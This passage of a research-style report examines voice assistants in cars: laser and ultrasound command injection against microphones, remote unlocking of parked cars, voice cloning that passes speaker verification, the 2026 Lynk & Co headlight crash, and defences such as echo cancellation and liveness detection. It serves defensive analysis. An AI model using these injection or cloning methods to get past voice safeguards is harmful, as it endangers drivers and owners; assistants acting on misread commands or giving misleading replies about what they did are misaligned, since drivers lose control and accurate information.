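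In a car, the obvious sources would be a passenger's phone or the car's own loudspeakers. FM radio does not transmit sound above about 15 kHz, so a broadcast could not carry these commands, although one did carry an altered song to a dictation app. A stream or an app could carry them if its audio format preserves such high frequencies and the car's loudspeakers can play them.

### Light that a microphone mistakes for sound

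Sugawara and colleagues found that a microphone also responds to a laser beam whose brightness follows a voice signal. The microphone's electrical output rises and falls with the brightness of the light, so the effect does not depend on the squared term.

Experiments suggest that the light acts on the chip inside a microphone as well as on the membrane, the thin plate that normally vibrates with sound. Accounts of the attack often mention only the membrane. The researchers opened a microphone's metal case and aimed a narrow beam at its parts one by one. The strongest signal came from the chip, which is next to the membrane and has circuits in which light produces a current. After they covered the chip with opaque resin, aiming at it no longer had any effect, but aiming at the membrane still produced a signal. They suggest that the light makes the membrane vibrate slightly, as Alexander Graham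 Bell observed with other materials in 1880. In a real attack, the beam enters through the small opening for sound and probably reaches both parts.

The team tested 17 smart speakers, phones and other devices with four commands each. They counted an attack as successful only if the device recognised every command three times in a row. With a beam no stronger than a legal laser pointer's, the attack worked on a Google Home and a first-generation Echo Plus at 110 metres, the length of the longest corridor available. With a stronger beam, it worked on 11 of the 17 devices at the end of a 50-metre corridor. Phones were much harder to attack, with ranges of only 5 to 10 metres.

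The range can end abruptly. A Google Home Mini recognised 39 of 40 commands from 20 metres, 27 of 40 from 25 metres, and none from 27 metres.

The researchers aimed a weak laser beam from a bell tower at a Google Home on an office windowsill 75 metres away. The command got through a closed double-glazed window, even though wind was shaking the laser. Invisible infrared light also worked at about 30 cm, but the team did not test it at longer range because of the risk of eye injuries.

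The laser beam has to hit the microphone's opening. A wide beam made aiming easier but reduced the range to about 10 metres. Any opaque object in the beam's path stops the attack, and Sugawara and colleagues expect that a thick fabric cover over the microphone would too. They also point out that a phone or watch moves while in use, which leaves an attacker little time to aim.

### Unlocking and starting a parked car

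Sugawara and colleagues also examined two cars that an owner could control through a home assistant. In both cases, the command goes to a smart speaker in the house rather than to the car's microphone. The assistant passes it to an online service linked to the owner's account, and that service contacts the car over the mobile network. Besides a laser, any sound that the speaker accepts as a command would start this process, including ordinary speech through an open window.

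The two cars allowed different things:

| | Tesla Model S, through a third-party service | Ford, through the carmaker's own service |
|---|---|---|
| Unlock the doors | Yes | Yes, with a PIN |
| Start the car or its engine | No, the key had to be nearby | Yes, with a PIN |
| Drive away without the key | No | No, the engine stopped when the driver shifted out of "Park" |
| Other functions tested | Location, boot, charging, climate control | – |

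Ford's service weakened its PIN protection by allowing unlimited guesses. Even if an attacker started the engine, it cut out as soon as someone tried to drive off. With voice commands alone, a thief could steal the contents of either car but not the car itself. An engine that starts unnoticed in a closed garage is also dangerous because it fills the garage with exhaust fumes. An attacker could also ask for the Tesla's location, but the assistant spoke the answer aloud in the owner's house, where a distant attacker could not easily hear it.

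These results describe the services as they were before November 2019, when the researchers published their findings after informing both carmakers. The team demonstrated remote access to convenience functions of a stationary car, though the results are sometimes cited as evidence that a laser can take control of a car. None of the functions tested operates the steering, brakes or headlights, and the paper reports no command sent to a moving car.

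### Reaching the microphone of a moving car

To affect a car on the road through its own assistant, an attacker has to get the signal into the cabin and to the microphone, and the recogniser has to understand it despite the noise. Of the devices in these experiments, only the Audi had a microphone built into a car, so most of what follows is inferred from tests on phones and smart speakers.

If an attacker at the roadside uses the 61-loudspeaker ultrasound array, which has a range of 7.6 metres, a car that passes right next to it with open windows is within range for about 15 metres of road. At 100 km/h, the car covers that distance in 0.55 seconds, which is too short for a wake word and a command. Closed windows would reduce the range. A car waiting at traffic lights is an easier target, but a wrong action there usually does less harm.

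A laser has the necessary range. At the same speed, a car takes about eight seconds to cover the 110 metres before and after the attacker. However, the beam would have to stay on a tiny opening throughout the command while the car vibrates and the angle constantly changes. The microphone may also be out of sight, such as behind a grille in the roof lining that faces the seats. The window in the bell tower experiment was clear and stationary, whereas car windows are curved, often tinted, and reflect light differently as the car passes.

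Cabin noise matters less than one might expect for short commands and more for long ones. Both Zhang and colleagues and Yan and colleagues played recorded background noise while attacking a device:

| Simulated place | Noise in decibels | Through the air, Apple Watch: "Hey Siri" | Through the air, Apple Watch: "Turn on airplane mode" | Through a table, Google Pixel: "OK Google" | Through a table, Google Pixel: "Read my message" |
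|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 55–65 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Café | 65–75 | 100% | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| Street; restaurant or airport for the table test | 75–85 | 90% | 30% | 100% | 80% |

A modern car at motorway speed is probably closer in noise level to the café than to the street, and at the café's level most of the commands still worked. Nearby conversation interfered with some commands. When people near the phone talked at more than 65 decibels, the assistant almost always added their words to the end of a dictated text message, though it ignored the extra words after short commands.

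Someone inside the car, or a device that travels with it, avoids most of these obstacles. A phone playing a manipulated video has no glass between it and the microphone, does not need to be aimed, and can repeat the command for the whole journey. It is also close to the microphone, although a phone on a passenger's lap is farther from a microphone in the roof than the 25 cm used in Xia and colleagues' standard test. Apps and media in the cabin are therefore a more plausible route than a stranger at the roadside, at least when the car is moving at speed.

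The assistant's reply offers some protection. If the car announces that it has switched something off, the driver knows something is wrong and can reverse it. An attacker could first order the assistant to lower its voice, but in a car this may also lower the music, which people would notice. Cars with separate volume settings for speech and music lack this safeguard, as the iPhones did. In most cases the announcement also comes after the action, so a driver who hears that the headlights are off is already driving in the dark.

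If the assistant asks a question before acting, an attacker who cannot hear inside the cabin has to guess when to answer. Yan and colleagues solved this with a hidden microphone, and a malicious app on a passenger's phone might also be able to listen. A person aiming a laser from a distance would have no way to hear the question, but might not need to if it is always the same and the answer is simply "yes".

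Parked cars that accept commands from the street, for instance to open a door, may be the most exposed to attacks from outside. Their outside microphones have no window in front of them, and an attacker can come close and take time to aim. The published ultrasound and laser experiments described here did not include such a car. Its microphones may have rain and wind covers that also block light, but ultrasound could still reach them if the covers let sound through.

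## What has gone wrong with voice control in cars

Two failures of voice control in cars drew wide attention in China in 2026: the Lynk & Co headlight crash in February and the sunroof that stayed open on Hainan in early summer. Both began with an ordinary request from someone in the car, and nothing in the reports suggests an attack.

### What people can operate by voice

*Voice Commands*, a page in Tesla's owner's manual, gives examples of what drivers can say after pressing a button on the steering wheel and waiting for a chime. The last column below adds what each command might do if nobody wanted it.

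| Function | Examples in the manual | Possible effect of an unwanted command |
|---|---|---|
| Climate | "Make it warmer", "Turn on/off rear defroster" | Discomfort, or a misted rear window |
| Wipers | "Speed up the wipers", "Turn on/off the wipers" | Loss of view in heavy rain |
| Charging | "Open/close charge port", "Start/stop charging" | A car without enough charge in the morning |
| Storage | "Open the glovebox" | Access to the contents |
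| Media and screen | "Skip to next", "The screen is too bright" | Distraction |

Tesla's examples include the wipers. Turning them off in heavy rain can leave a driver unable to see, much as turning off the headlights does at night. The examples do not include the headlights, but Tesla describes the list as incomplete.

Some commands work only when the car is in Park, such as the one for Sentry Mode, which monitors a parked car through its cameras. Passengers can use the wake word "Hey Tesla" once someone has enabled it and chosen the seats it works from. According to the manual, "Hey Tesla" does not work from outside the car and cannot control safety and security features. It can close a window, so Tesla evidently does not consider windows a safety or security feature.

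Older systems accepted far fewer phrasings. Volvo's 2017 manual tells the driver to press a button and say a set phrase, such as "Raise temperature" or "Air on feet". Tesla says its system understands natural requests. "The screen is too bright" isn't worded as a command, so the software has to infer that the driver wants a dimmer screen.

Carmakers are now installing assistants built on large language models, which can act on requests worded in ways no engineer anticipated. For example, Auto Connected Car News (2026) reported in September that Volvo's updated XC40 comes with Google's Gemini. Such a model should fail less often when a driver words a request unusually. But it may also act on a sentence that a system with a fixed list of commands would have rejected, and the action may be wrong. Engineers can test only a sample of the sentences a language model accepts, not all of them as they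 can with a fixed list.

J.D. Power (2024), a market research firm, studied Chinese cars with Tongji University and reported that voice commands for common functions succeeded 98.6% of the time, or failed about once in 71 requests. The figure covers only the models that won the study's awards, so the average car probably did worse. It also doesn't show how often a failed request had the wrong effect rather than no effect, which matters more for safety. In the same cars, a common task on the touchscreen took an average of 2.42 steps, up 0.56 from the year before. The extra steps give drivers more reason to use voice commands instead.

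### The Lynk & Co crash

The car in the February crash was a Z20, a small electric SUV from Lynk & Co, a brand of the Chinese carmaker Geely. The Hong Kong news site HK01 (2026) gives the owner's version, which he had told to the Chinese newspaper Dahe Daily:

1. On 25 February 2026 he was driving on a stretch of highway without street lights. He said the wake word, "Lynk Lynk", and asked the car to turn off all reading lights.
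2. The car turned off all its lights, including the headlights.
3. He asked for the lights to come back on, but spoke so fast that the system did not recognise the command.
4. He called the assistant several more times, as the dashcam video shows, and it replied that it couldn't do that yet.
5. The car hit the guardrail. Nobody was injured.

*Driver Crashes After Unintentionally Disabling Headlights With a Voice Command* (Ismail, 2026) cites both a dashcam video of the crash and a confirmation from the company, so the basic facts are well supported. However, the video cannot show what text or intent the software derived from the command, and the company's statement does not explain how the error arose.

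Reports also disagree on when the crash happened and what the car hit. HK01 puts the crash in the early hours of 25 February, but most reports put it in the evening, which fits better with the company's 26 February statement referring to "last night". InsideEVs' *A Software Glitched Turned Off The Lights, Then The Car Crashed* says the car hit the median, while Ismail describes a barrier off the right side of the road, which would have been the outer edge because traffic in China keeps to the right.

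#### Who spoke, and what they said

Most accounts, including HK01's, say the driver gave the command, but Gasgoo's *When Voice Can Turn Off Headlights, Who Controls Safety?* (2026) says a passenger "accidentally triggered" it. Gasgoo, a car industry news service, gives no source for this detail, so the owner's version is better supported. If a passenger did give the command, a rule that only the driver may control the lights could have stopped it.

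The owner said he used the wake word on purpose, so the error was that the assistant misunderstood his request, though Gasgoo's wording could also suggest a false activation.

The exact request is also uncertain. HK01 quotes "turn off all reading lights", while Global Times' *Lynk & Co moves swiftly to fix voice-controlled lighting issue* (2026) and Sing Tao Headline (2026), a Hong Kong news site, give it as "turn off the reading light". The word "all" would make the error much easier to explain, because removing *yuedu* ("reading") from the Mandarin *guanbi suoyou yuedu deng* leaves *guanbi suoyou deng*, or "turn off all lights".

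Internet Info Agency (2026), a Chinese car news service, reported on 1 March that the system had taken the request to mean all the vehicle's lights. The recogniser may have missed the word "reading", or the interpretation step may have chosen too broad an action from a correct transcript. The published evidence does not show which of these happened, or whether a language model was involved.

Reports agree that the headlights went off but differ on which other lights did. Caixin's *Smart Car That Mistakenly Turned Off Headlights Sparks Safety Debate* (2026) says the car turned off the headlights instead of the reading lights, which would mean it had picked the wrong lights. Global Times says the headlights went off as well as the reading lights. Sing Tao Headline includes the tail lights, and an earlier report of 27 February by Internet Info Agency (2026) says all interior and exterior lights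 went out. If the tail lights were off, drivers behind would also have had trouble seeing the car.

#### Why the driver could not get the lights back

The first command took effect at once, but the commands to undo it failed, possibly for more than one reason. HK01 reports that the owner spoke too fast, and Internet Info Agency says that the system did not respond to several attempts to wake it. But the assistant must have woken and processed something at least once, because it replied that it couldn't do that yet. Taken literally, the reply means that the assistant could turn the headlights off but not on. It may equally have been a stock answer to requests the software didn't understand.

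A driver who has just lost sight of the road is likely to speak faster and louder than usual, and voice recognition tends to work worse on such speech. If each attempt, including the reply, takes four seconds, a car at 100 km/h travels about 330 metres during three attempts.

Turning the lights on by hand was not easy either. Owners quoted by World Journal (2026), a Chinese-language newspaper, said that the Z20 has no physical headlight switch. A stalk on the steering column operates the wipers and some of the lights, but the headlight setting is in a menu on the screen. Some owners told Gasgoo that pulling and holding the high-beam lever turned on the high beams, but that they then had to restart the system to restore normal operation.

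Lynk & Co owners also told Gasgoo that they had noticed the flaw long before the crash. Gasgoo does not say whether any of them had reported it to the company. If they had, the company could have fixed it before the crash.

#### The apology and the update

On 26 February Mu Jun, deputy general manager of Lynk & Co's sales company, apologised on the social network Weibo. (Global Times calls him the chief executive.) He confirmed that a voice command had wrongly turned off the headlights of a moving Z20 and said that the company had already sent a remote software update. After the update, drivers could turn off the headlights only by hand while the car was moving. According to Internet Info Agency, the update applied to every Z20 and installed automatically once the car was online.

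The company blocked the command in about a day, which suggests that the fix was technically simple and that nobody had thought of it before. The new rule should keep the headlights on even if the software makes the same mistake again. Mu's statement covers only the headlights, not other functions that affect the driver's view, such as the wipers. Mu also did not mention the failed attempts to turn the lights back on.

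Observers disagreed about whether an update was enough. Some told Internet Info Agency (2026) in March that a defect like this called for a formal recall. Zhang Xiang, secretary-general of the International Intelligent Vehicle Engineering Association, told Global Times that he saw it as a problem of a developing technology, not a failure of product quality. He expected voice recognition to take another five to ten years, or longer, to mature. That is a weak defence of the Z20, because the rule Lynk & Co added within a day does not require better voice recognition.

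Lei Wen, a lawyer Gasgoo interviewed, said the owner could sue both the manufacturer and the seller if the error and the lack of a physical emergency control amounted to a product defect. He thought the manufacturer might be less liable if it had given buyers full instructions for the manual controls. A workaround that only experienced owners know would hardly count as full instructions.

### What owners found in other cars

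After the crash, owners of many brands informally tested their own cars by asking them to turn off the headlights. Most reports omit the software version, the number of attempts and the number of cars, and the carmakers changed some of the software within days. The table shows what World Journal and Internet Info Agency (2026) reported.

| Car | Request | Reported result | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|
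| Zeekr 007 | "Turn off the headlights" | Refused | Voice control of this kind works only in Park |
| Zeekr 007 | "Turn off all vehicle lights" | All lights went off | Admitted the error for some models and changed the software |
| Deepal S05 | "Turn off all lights" | Exterior lights went off | Called it an isolated bug and fixed it by remote software update |
| Tesla | Turn off the headlights | Refused, with a request to park first | None reported |
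| Xiaomi | Turn off the headlights | Refused until the car is in Park | None reported |
| XPeng | Turn off the headlights | Possible only through a shortcut the owner has set up | Low beams have to be turned off by hand |

The Zeekr 007 test is the most informative because the owner tried two phrasings under the same conditions, with the car stationary, Drive selected and the headlights set to automatic. The voice assistant refused the specific request, saying that the car's current state did not allow this by voice, but immediately carried out the vaguer and more dangerous one. The owner then pushed the light stalk forward, which had no effect, and had to pull it back to turn on the high beams.

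Zeekr had apparently attached its safety check to the intent "headlights off". "All lights off" was a separate intent that included the headlights but had no check. Internet Info Agency later reported the same fault in another model, the Zeekr 001. Zeekr, which also belongs to Geely, confirmed that a few vague commands could turn off the exterior lights of some models. It said it had improved how the software interpreted such commands and had begun checking safety-related functions in all its cars. Its new rule requires the car to be in Park and the request to name the exterior lights explicitly.

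The comparison does not establish that Tesla and Xiaomi cars are safer, although it made them look safer and Sing Tao Headline reported that both had won praise. The published replies from these cars answered a request to turn off the headlights, which the Zeekr also refused. A test of whether either car is safer would also need to include "turn off all lights", preferably in several versions.

A voice assistant may also refuse to turn off lights that have already gone off. Deepal, a brand of the carmaker Changan, described cases in which the assistant then told the user to turn them off by hand. A driver who believed that reply might look for the cause of the darkness in the wrong place.

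Models from the same manufacturer can also behave differently. Owners of other models from the brand involved in the crash told Gasgoo that their cars refused to turn off the lights in Drive. Results for one model are therefore weak evidence about the rest of a company's range. The reports also fail to separate three conditions that software can treat differently: a car in motion, a stationary car in Drive and a car in Park. A rule based on speed might allow a driver to turn the headlights off at a red light and then set off without them, whereas a rule that requires Park would prevent this.

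The owners tested only the lights, because the news was about the lights. The same gap could exist wherever one phrase covers several functions. A command such as "close everything" might also close a window while someone's arm is in it.

### The sunroof in Hainan

In the Hainan case, which Huang reported on 2 July 2026, the voice assistant in a hired car failed to close the sunroof in the rain despite the driver's repeated commands. A passenger posted a video of his attempts. The rain soaked the whole interior before he closed the sunroof by hand.

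According to the passenger, the driver said the sunroof had opened by itself. If so, the assistant may have acted on a false activation before it failed to respond, but an electrical fault or an accidental touch of a switch would have looked the same to the people in the car. The only evidence is one video and the passenger's account of what the driver said, so the cause remains unknown.

Rain noise, one of the causes Huang's engineer suggested, may also explain why repeating the command did not help. Closing the sunroof would have removed much of the noise, but the assistant first had to recognize the command over that noise. Engineers at several carmakers told Huang that assistants commonly respond slowly or not at all in rainstorms.

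The Lynk & Co driver had a similar problem, since the stress of losing the lights probably affected his speech. In both cars, voice control was least reliable when the driver most needed it. The Hainan driver could close the roof by hand, and getting wet is far less dangerous than driving in the dark. But the same failure with wipers or a defroster could keep the driver from seeing the road.

Most complaints about voice control are less dramatic. Huang cites a 2026 J.D. Power study of new electric and plug-in cars in China, in which owners complained of slow responses, stilted dialogue and poor recognition, particularly of long commands. The study counted 231 problems per 100 cars. Infotainment, which includes voice control, screens and media, was the largest source of complaints for the third year in a row, with 14.3% of the total, or about 33 per 100 cars.

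### Why other causes are hard to identify

Neither the Lynk & Co crash nor the Hainan case shows how often media audio, phone calls or passengers' conversations set off a car's voice assistant. The San Diego broadcast and Burger King advertisement incidents happened in homes, and researchers tested altered songs mostly in laboratories. The two Chinese cases became known because someone had a video of a striking result. If a podcast turned on a seat heater, the driver would probably turn it off and forget about it.

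A crash caused by an adversarial sound might leave little evidence. The people in the car would remember a song with some noise in it, and investigators would find that the headlights had gone off after a voice command. To tell an attack from a command that the assistant had misinterpreted, they would need a recording of the sound that reached the microphone.

Such a recording may not exist. Tesla's manual says that the company does not collect audio of voice commands, deletes the transcriptions promptly after processing them, and does not link them to the owner's account or the car. This protects the occupants' privacy, but it also means that no one could find out from Tesla's servers afterwards what a particular car had picked up. A dashcam that records sound inside the cabin could provide some of the missing evidence, although it would not capture ultrasound unless its microphone happened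 to respond to it as the car's does.

News reports are a poor measure of how often these events occur. A driver who has just crashed may not know that the assistant was involved, particularly if it activated when nobody had addressed it and gave only a short reply.

### How often a false activation could be dangerous

A rough calculation can show how large the problem might be across many cars. Let

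$$H=N\cdot h\cdot r\cdot p\cdot(1-b)$$

where H is the number of hazardous actions per day and

- N is the number of cars,
- h is the number of hours each car is driven per day,
- r is the number of false activations per hour,
- p is the share of false activations followed by words that form a hazardous command,
- b is the share of hazardous commands that an interlock blocks.

Suppose an assistant wakes falsely once every 100 hours, one false activation in 10,000 leads to a hazardous command, and there is no interlock. A car would then perform one hazardous action per million hours of driving, on average. For someone who drives an hour a day, that is one about every 2,700 years. Across the 20 million cars in the earlier example, each driven for an hour a day, there would be 20 a day.

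These inputs are assumptions, and the result changes in proportion to each of them:

| Change to the assumptions | Hazardous actions per day |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| 0.1 false activations an hour instead of 0.01 | 200 |
| One in a million followed by a hazardous command, instead of one in 10,000 | 0.2 |
| An interlock that blocks 99% of hazardous commands | 0.2 |
| Wake-free mode that wrongly accepts 0.6 sentences an hour | 1,200 |

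The last row probably understates the risk of wake-free mode. The mode's classifier accepts sentences that resemble commands, so its errors should be more likely to lead to an action than ordinary false activations are.

The least certain input is p, because hazardous commands follow false activations so rarely that a test would need an enormous amount of audio to find a few. The value of p also depends on the car, and is close to zero if the assistant cannot operate the lights, wipers, doors or windows.

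A hazardous action also does not always cause a crash. Turning off the headlights does little harm at noon or in a traffic jam, and a driver may notice and correct the error in time. If one hazardous action in 1,000 led to a crash, 20 such actions a day would cause about seven crashes a year.

The estimate leaves out wrong intents such as the one in the Lynk & Co crash. Suppose the drivers of the same 20 million cars each give four commands in their hour of driving, and 1.4% of these fail, as in J.D. Power's award-winning models. That is 1.12 million failures a day. If one in 10,000 of them caused a hazardous action, there would be 112 such actions a day, more than five times as many as from false activations. This comparison depends on two invented numbers, but it shows that improving the wake-word detector alone may leave most of the danger. An interlock would reduce both kinds of error.

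Twenty hazardous actions a day would be about 7,300 a year, far more than the handful of cases that became news in China. Most may have passed without harm or without anyone recognising the cause. The assumed rate may also be too high, since many cars already refuse some dangerous commands. The public record is too incomplete to decide between these explanations.

Such events could also occur in clusters, which an average does not show. In the same fleet, about 830,000 cars are on the road at an average moment. If 1% of them are tuned to the same radio station, an advertisement containing the wake word and a command would play in about 8,300 cars at once. Echo cancellation would stop the command in many of them, perhaps nearly all, but if it failed in one car in 100, about 80 cars would receive the command within the same second.

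## Checking who or what is speaking

Several checks can reject a sound because of its source, regardless of the words it contains. Some act at the microphone, and others only after the wake word. Published tests of the later checks mostly report an equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of attacks accepted equals the share of genuine requests rejected. It is 0% for a perfect check and 50% for random guessing.

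### At the microphone

Ultrasound is easiest to stop before the microphone and amplifier turn it into a voice signal. This requires hardware whose output stays proportional to the sound. The iPhone 6 Plus had such hardware, but it also picked up quiet speech poorly.

Nobody will replace the microphones in cars already on the road, but software can look for traces of the distortion. The recogniser receives the attacker's voice signal m plus an unwanted part, m²/2. Suppose the voice contains two tones of strength A, at 200 and 220 Hz. Half the square of their sum then includes the term

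$$\tfrac12A^2\cos(2\pi\cdot 20\,t)$$

This is a 20 Hz tone, well below the human voice. If A is 0.2, the trace's strength is 0.02, a tenth of each voice tone. Software can therefore measure the energy below about 50 Hz and test whether it rises and falls with the square of the speech. An attacker can shrink the trace by sending a weaker voice signal. At A = 0.1, the trace is only a twentieth as strong as each voice tone. A moving car also produces a lot of low rumble, which could hide the trace, so a detection rate from a quiet laboratory would be weak evidence of performance on the road.

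The simplest protection against laser light is an opaque microphone cover that lets sound through. A device with several microphones could also compare their signals, because a voice reaches every microphone in a cabin within a few milliseconds, whereas a narrow beam produces a signal in only one. The Echo Plus has several microphones but still accepted Sugawara and colleagues' laser commands, so its software evidently didn't make this comparison. A wide beam could also cover two microphone openings that are close together, and a blocked or broken microphone might make genuine commands look like an attack.

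### Subtracting the device's own playback

Echo cancellation starts from two inputs, the microphone signal y and a copy of the playback x:

$$y=h*x+v\qquad\qquad e=y-\hat h*x$$

Here h describes how the loudspeaker, the cabin and the microphone change the playback, and v is everything else, including the driver's voice. Because h is unknown, the software applies an estimate, ĥ, to the copy and subtracts the result. If only music is playing, the remainder e should be close to zero. Anything left over then means that ĥ is slightly wrong, so the software keeps making small corrections to it.

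Suppose the radio reaches the microphone with ten times the power of the driver's voice, and subtraction removes 99.9% of that power. The remaining radio sound has a hundredth of the power of the voice, so the recogniser should recognise the driver's words easily. But if the driver is silent, the faint remainder is the only speech in the signal, and automatic gain control may amplify it. The radio may therefore still trigger the assistant even when echo cancellation is good enough for recognising the driver's speech. In tests by Esposito and colleagues, Amazon Echo speakers acted on commands played through their own loudspeakers, which shows that this happens in real products.

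The estimate also becomes wrong when someone opens a window or moves a seat, and it takes a moment to correct. A loudspeaker at high volume adds distortion that is not in the copy. Subtraction does not involve rejecting any speaker, but it can degrade the driver's voice enough to cause a missed activation.

The car can also run the wake-word detector on its copy of the playback and ignore any wake word that appears in both the copy and the microphone signal at the same moment. This would work even if the subtraction left some of the radio sound behind. It would wrongly ignore a driver only if the radio played the wake word at the same moment. Neither method helps against a video playing on a passenger's phone.

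### Fingerprints of known broadcasts

An audio fingerprint is a compact summary of a recording that software can quickly compare with incoming sound. Amazon uses fingerprints to stop its advertisements from waking customers' speakers. The company has the audio for a Super Bowl commercial in advance, so the team fingerprints the entire sample and stores the result, according to Amazon scientist Mike Rodehorst in Popular Science's *An ‘acoustic fingerprint’ should keep Alexa from waking during Amazon’s Super Bowl*.

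Schönherr and colleagues found the stored fingerprints on their first-generation Echo. The speaker could store 50 and received about 40 new ones roughly every week, mostly of current advertisements for Amazon products. It compared incoming sound with this list before sending anything to the server, where Amazon keeps a larger set. The Echo also reported matches for commercials that were not on its list, so it might wrongly reject other sounds too, but nobody has published how often this happens.

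A live broadcast leaves no time to prepare a fingerprint, so Amazon looks for the same sound arriving from many homes at once. An algorithm on the server detects the matching audio and keeps additional devices from responding, according to the company's explanation quoted in Quartz. Amazon estimates that this stops 80 to 90% of devices (Fortune, 2018). The first speakers to send the sound presumably still respond, because the server has nothing to compare it with yet.

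In the earlier example, an advertisement got past echo cancellation in about 80 cars within the same second. At Amazon's rate, 8 to 16 of them would still carry out the command. The method also requires the audio to reach a shared server, so it can't protect a car that recognises "open the window" on board. A fingerprint identifies a particular recording, not the words in it, which is why Burger King could get past Google's block with altered versions of its advertisement.

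### Liveness detection

A loudspeaker and a human mouth send sound into a room differently, and several microphones together can pick up some of that difference. Meng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Your Microphone Array Retains Your Identity*, describe a method for smart speakers whose microphones form a circle. For each frequency f, the software takes the logarithm of the strength y at each of the N microphones and calculates how widely these values spread:

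$$A_F(f)=\operatorname{std}\big[\log y_1(f),\,\log y_2(f),\dots,\log y_N(f)\big]$$

When the microphones are arranged in a circle, moving the sound source changes its distance from each microphone but hardly changes the spread of those distances. The result therefore depends mainly on what produced the sound. A trained classifier combines it with other features to determine whether the source is a person or a loudspeaker.

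The team recorded 20 people and replayed their commands through 14 devices. The classifier accepted 13 of 22,539 replayed commands and refused 40 of 10,241 genuine ones. It also detected all 200 adversarial sounds tested, which were made with two earlier attack methods. However, the classifier had been trained on genuine and replayed speech from the same people. For people it had not been trained on, accuracy fell to 93% overall and to 75% for one person. Background noise reduced overall accuracy more, from 98.8% at 45 decibels to 86.3% at 65 decibels, and a car on a motorway is probably at least that loud. The paper appeared online in 2025, but the survey *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023) dates the method to 2022.

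A more recent comparison includes a moving vehicle. In *Multi-Channel Replay Speech Detection using Acoustic Maps*, Neri and Virtanen (2026) compared their own method, which maps how much sound arrives from each direction, with five earlier ones. They used ReMASC, which they call the only public set of real multi-microphone recordings for this task. When the training data included the vehicle, equal error rates in the vehicle ranged from 9.1% to 22.1%. When the methods were trained only on outdoor and indoor recordings, the best had a rate of 24.2% and the other five were between 43% and 50%, little or no better than chance. The new method's rate rose from 21.7% to 43.2%.

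A carmaker can record training data in every model it sells, so the lower range better indicates what a finished product might achieve. Even at 9.1%, a driver who gives four commands a day would have one refused about every three days.

### Speaker verification and cloned voices

Speaker verification compares a new utterance with recordings that the owner made when setting up the assistant. A neural network turns each into a list of numbers, u and w, that describes the voice and largely ignores the words. The software then computes their similarity:

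$$s=\frac{u\cdot w}{|u|\,|w|}$$

Two identical lists give s = 1, and the check accepts the speaker if s exceeds a threshold. This works well against strangers who speak normally but does nothing against a recording of the owner, because the recorded voice is the owner's. Schönherr and colleagues note that this is why voice profiles on home speakers are not meant for security. The devices wake for anyone and use the profiles to choose whose calendar or playlist to use.

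With voice cloning, an attacker no longer needs a recording of the speaker saying the right words. In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained three free voice-cloning programs on 20 minutes of speech from each of 50 Mandarin speakers. They set the verification threshold to accept only one in 10,000 other people.

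| Cloning program | Average similarity to the real speaker | Clones that passed |
|---|---|---|
| RVC | 0.558 | 43.1% |
| GPT-SoVITS | 0.598 | 56.2% |
| Bert-VITS2 | 0.679 | 82.7% |

Genuine recordings of the same person typically score between 0.6 and 0.8, so the best clones fall in the middle of the genuine range. A threshold high enough to stop them would also reject many owners. The paper's abstract refers to commercial systems, but the model it describes is a research design trained by the team, so the system in a particular car could do better or worse.

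One answer is to add a detector that looks for signs of synthetic speech. Hong and colleagues built one with an equal error rate of 0.83% on clones from the three programs it had trained on. The rate was 24.84% on speech from eight other systems. That second test had only 326 recordings, but the gap is too large to be chance. Background noise with a tenth of the voice's power raised the rate from 0.83% to 16.24%, although training on noisy speech reduced it to 2.55%. A carmaker could therefore train a detector to handle noise, but could not train it on cloning programs that do not exist yet.

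An average error rate can also hide the attacks that a detector handles worst. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) presents the data and rules of a public competition for such detectors. On that data, *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) reports an equal error rate of 3.60% over 16 kinds of attack. The rate ranged from 0.48% for the easiest attack to 7.74% for the hardest, which a real attacker would choose.

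In a car, an attacker would normally play the clone through a loudspeaker, which makes it harder to detect. In *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection*, Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2025) played synthetic and human speech through 109 combinations of loudspeaker and microphone, and the equal error rate of their best detector rose from 4.7% to 18.2%. Adding noise to the original files had hardly any effect, so the loudspeaker and the room seem to blur the small flaws that reveal synthetic speech. Training the detector with the echoes of the actual recording set-ups reduced the rate only to about 11%.

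The same detector classified 97.7% of the replayed human speech as genuine, which was correct for its purpose because the speech was human. A detector of this type would therefore also accept a radio presenter's voice, so it cannot replace liveness detection.

He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReplayFactor*, trained a single network to distinguish human speech from synthetic and live speech from replayed. On a public test with unfamiliar conditions, it cut the equal error rate from 11.86% to 3.05%. The team then recorded about 185,000 replayed synthetic sentences in Chinese, many of them about payments. When both the speech generator and the playback or recording equipment were new to the network, it labelled 74% of these sentences correctly. It may have labelled some of the other 26% as another kind of attack, which would also lead to a refusal. The phones and smart glasses that made the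 recordings were at most 50 cm from the loudspeaker, closer than many car loudspeakers are to the microphone.

The driver of a hired car has not enrolled their voice, and neither has a friend who takes over on a long trip. The manufacturer must either accept commands from people who have not enrolled or refuse them functions they may need.

### What a car adds

Some features of a car make it easier to check who or what is speaking than it is in a living room. Most media audio comes from the car's own loudspeakers, so the car already has the signal, and people sit in fixed places. Many cars also have several microphones and a camera that faces the driver.

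Several microphones can locate a voice by comparing when it reaches each of them. Sound takes about 2.9 milliseconds to travel a metre, so a voice can reach the nearer of two microphones a metre apart up to 47 measurements earlier, at the usual 16,000 per second. *LSZone* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses such differences to separate the voices in a simulated cabin with six seats and a microphone for each. Without processing, the speech recogniser produced text for 90.8% of the clips from seats where nobody was speaking. With LSZone, it did so for 10.3%, rising to 14.7% when three people spoke at once. The method takes 0.37 seconds of computing per second of sound on a server processor, so it could keep up with a conversation if the car's own hardware were not much slower.

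Unlike simulated passengers, real ones move around. *CabinSep* (2025) points out that when people lean towards the border between two zones, the software may assign their speech to the neighbouring seat. It could then mistake a child leaning forward between the front seats for the driver.

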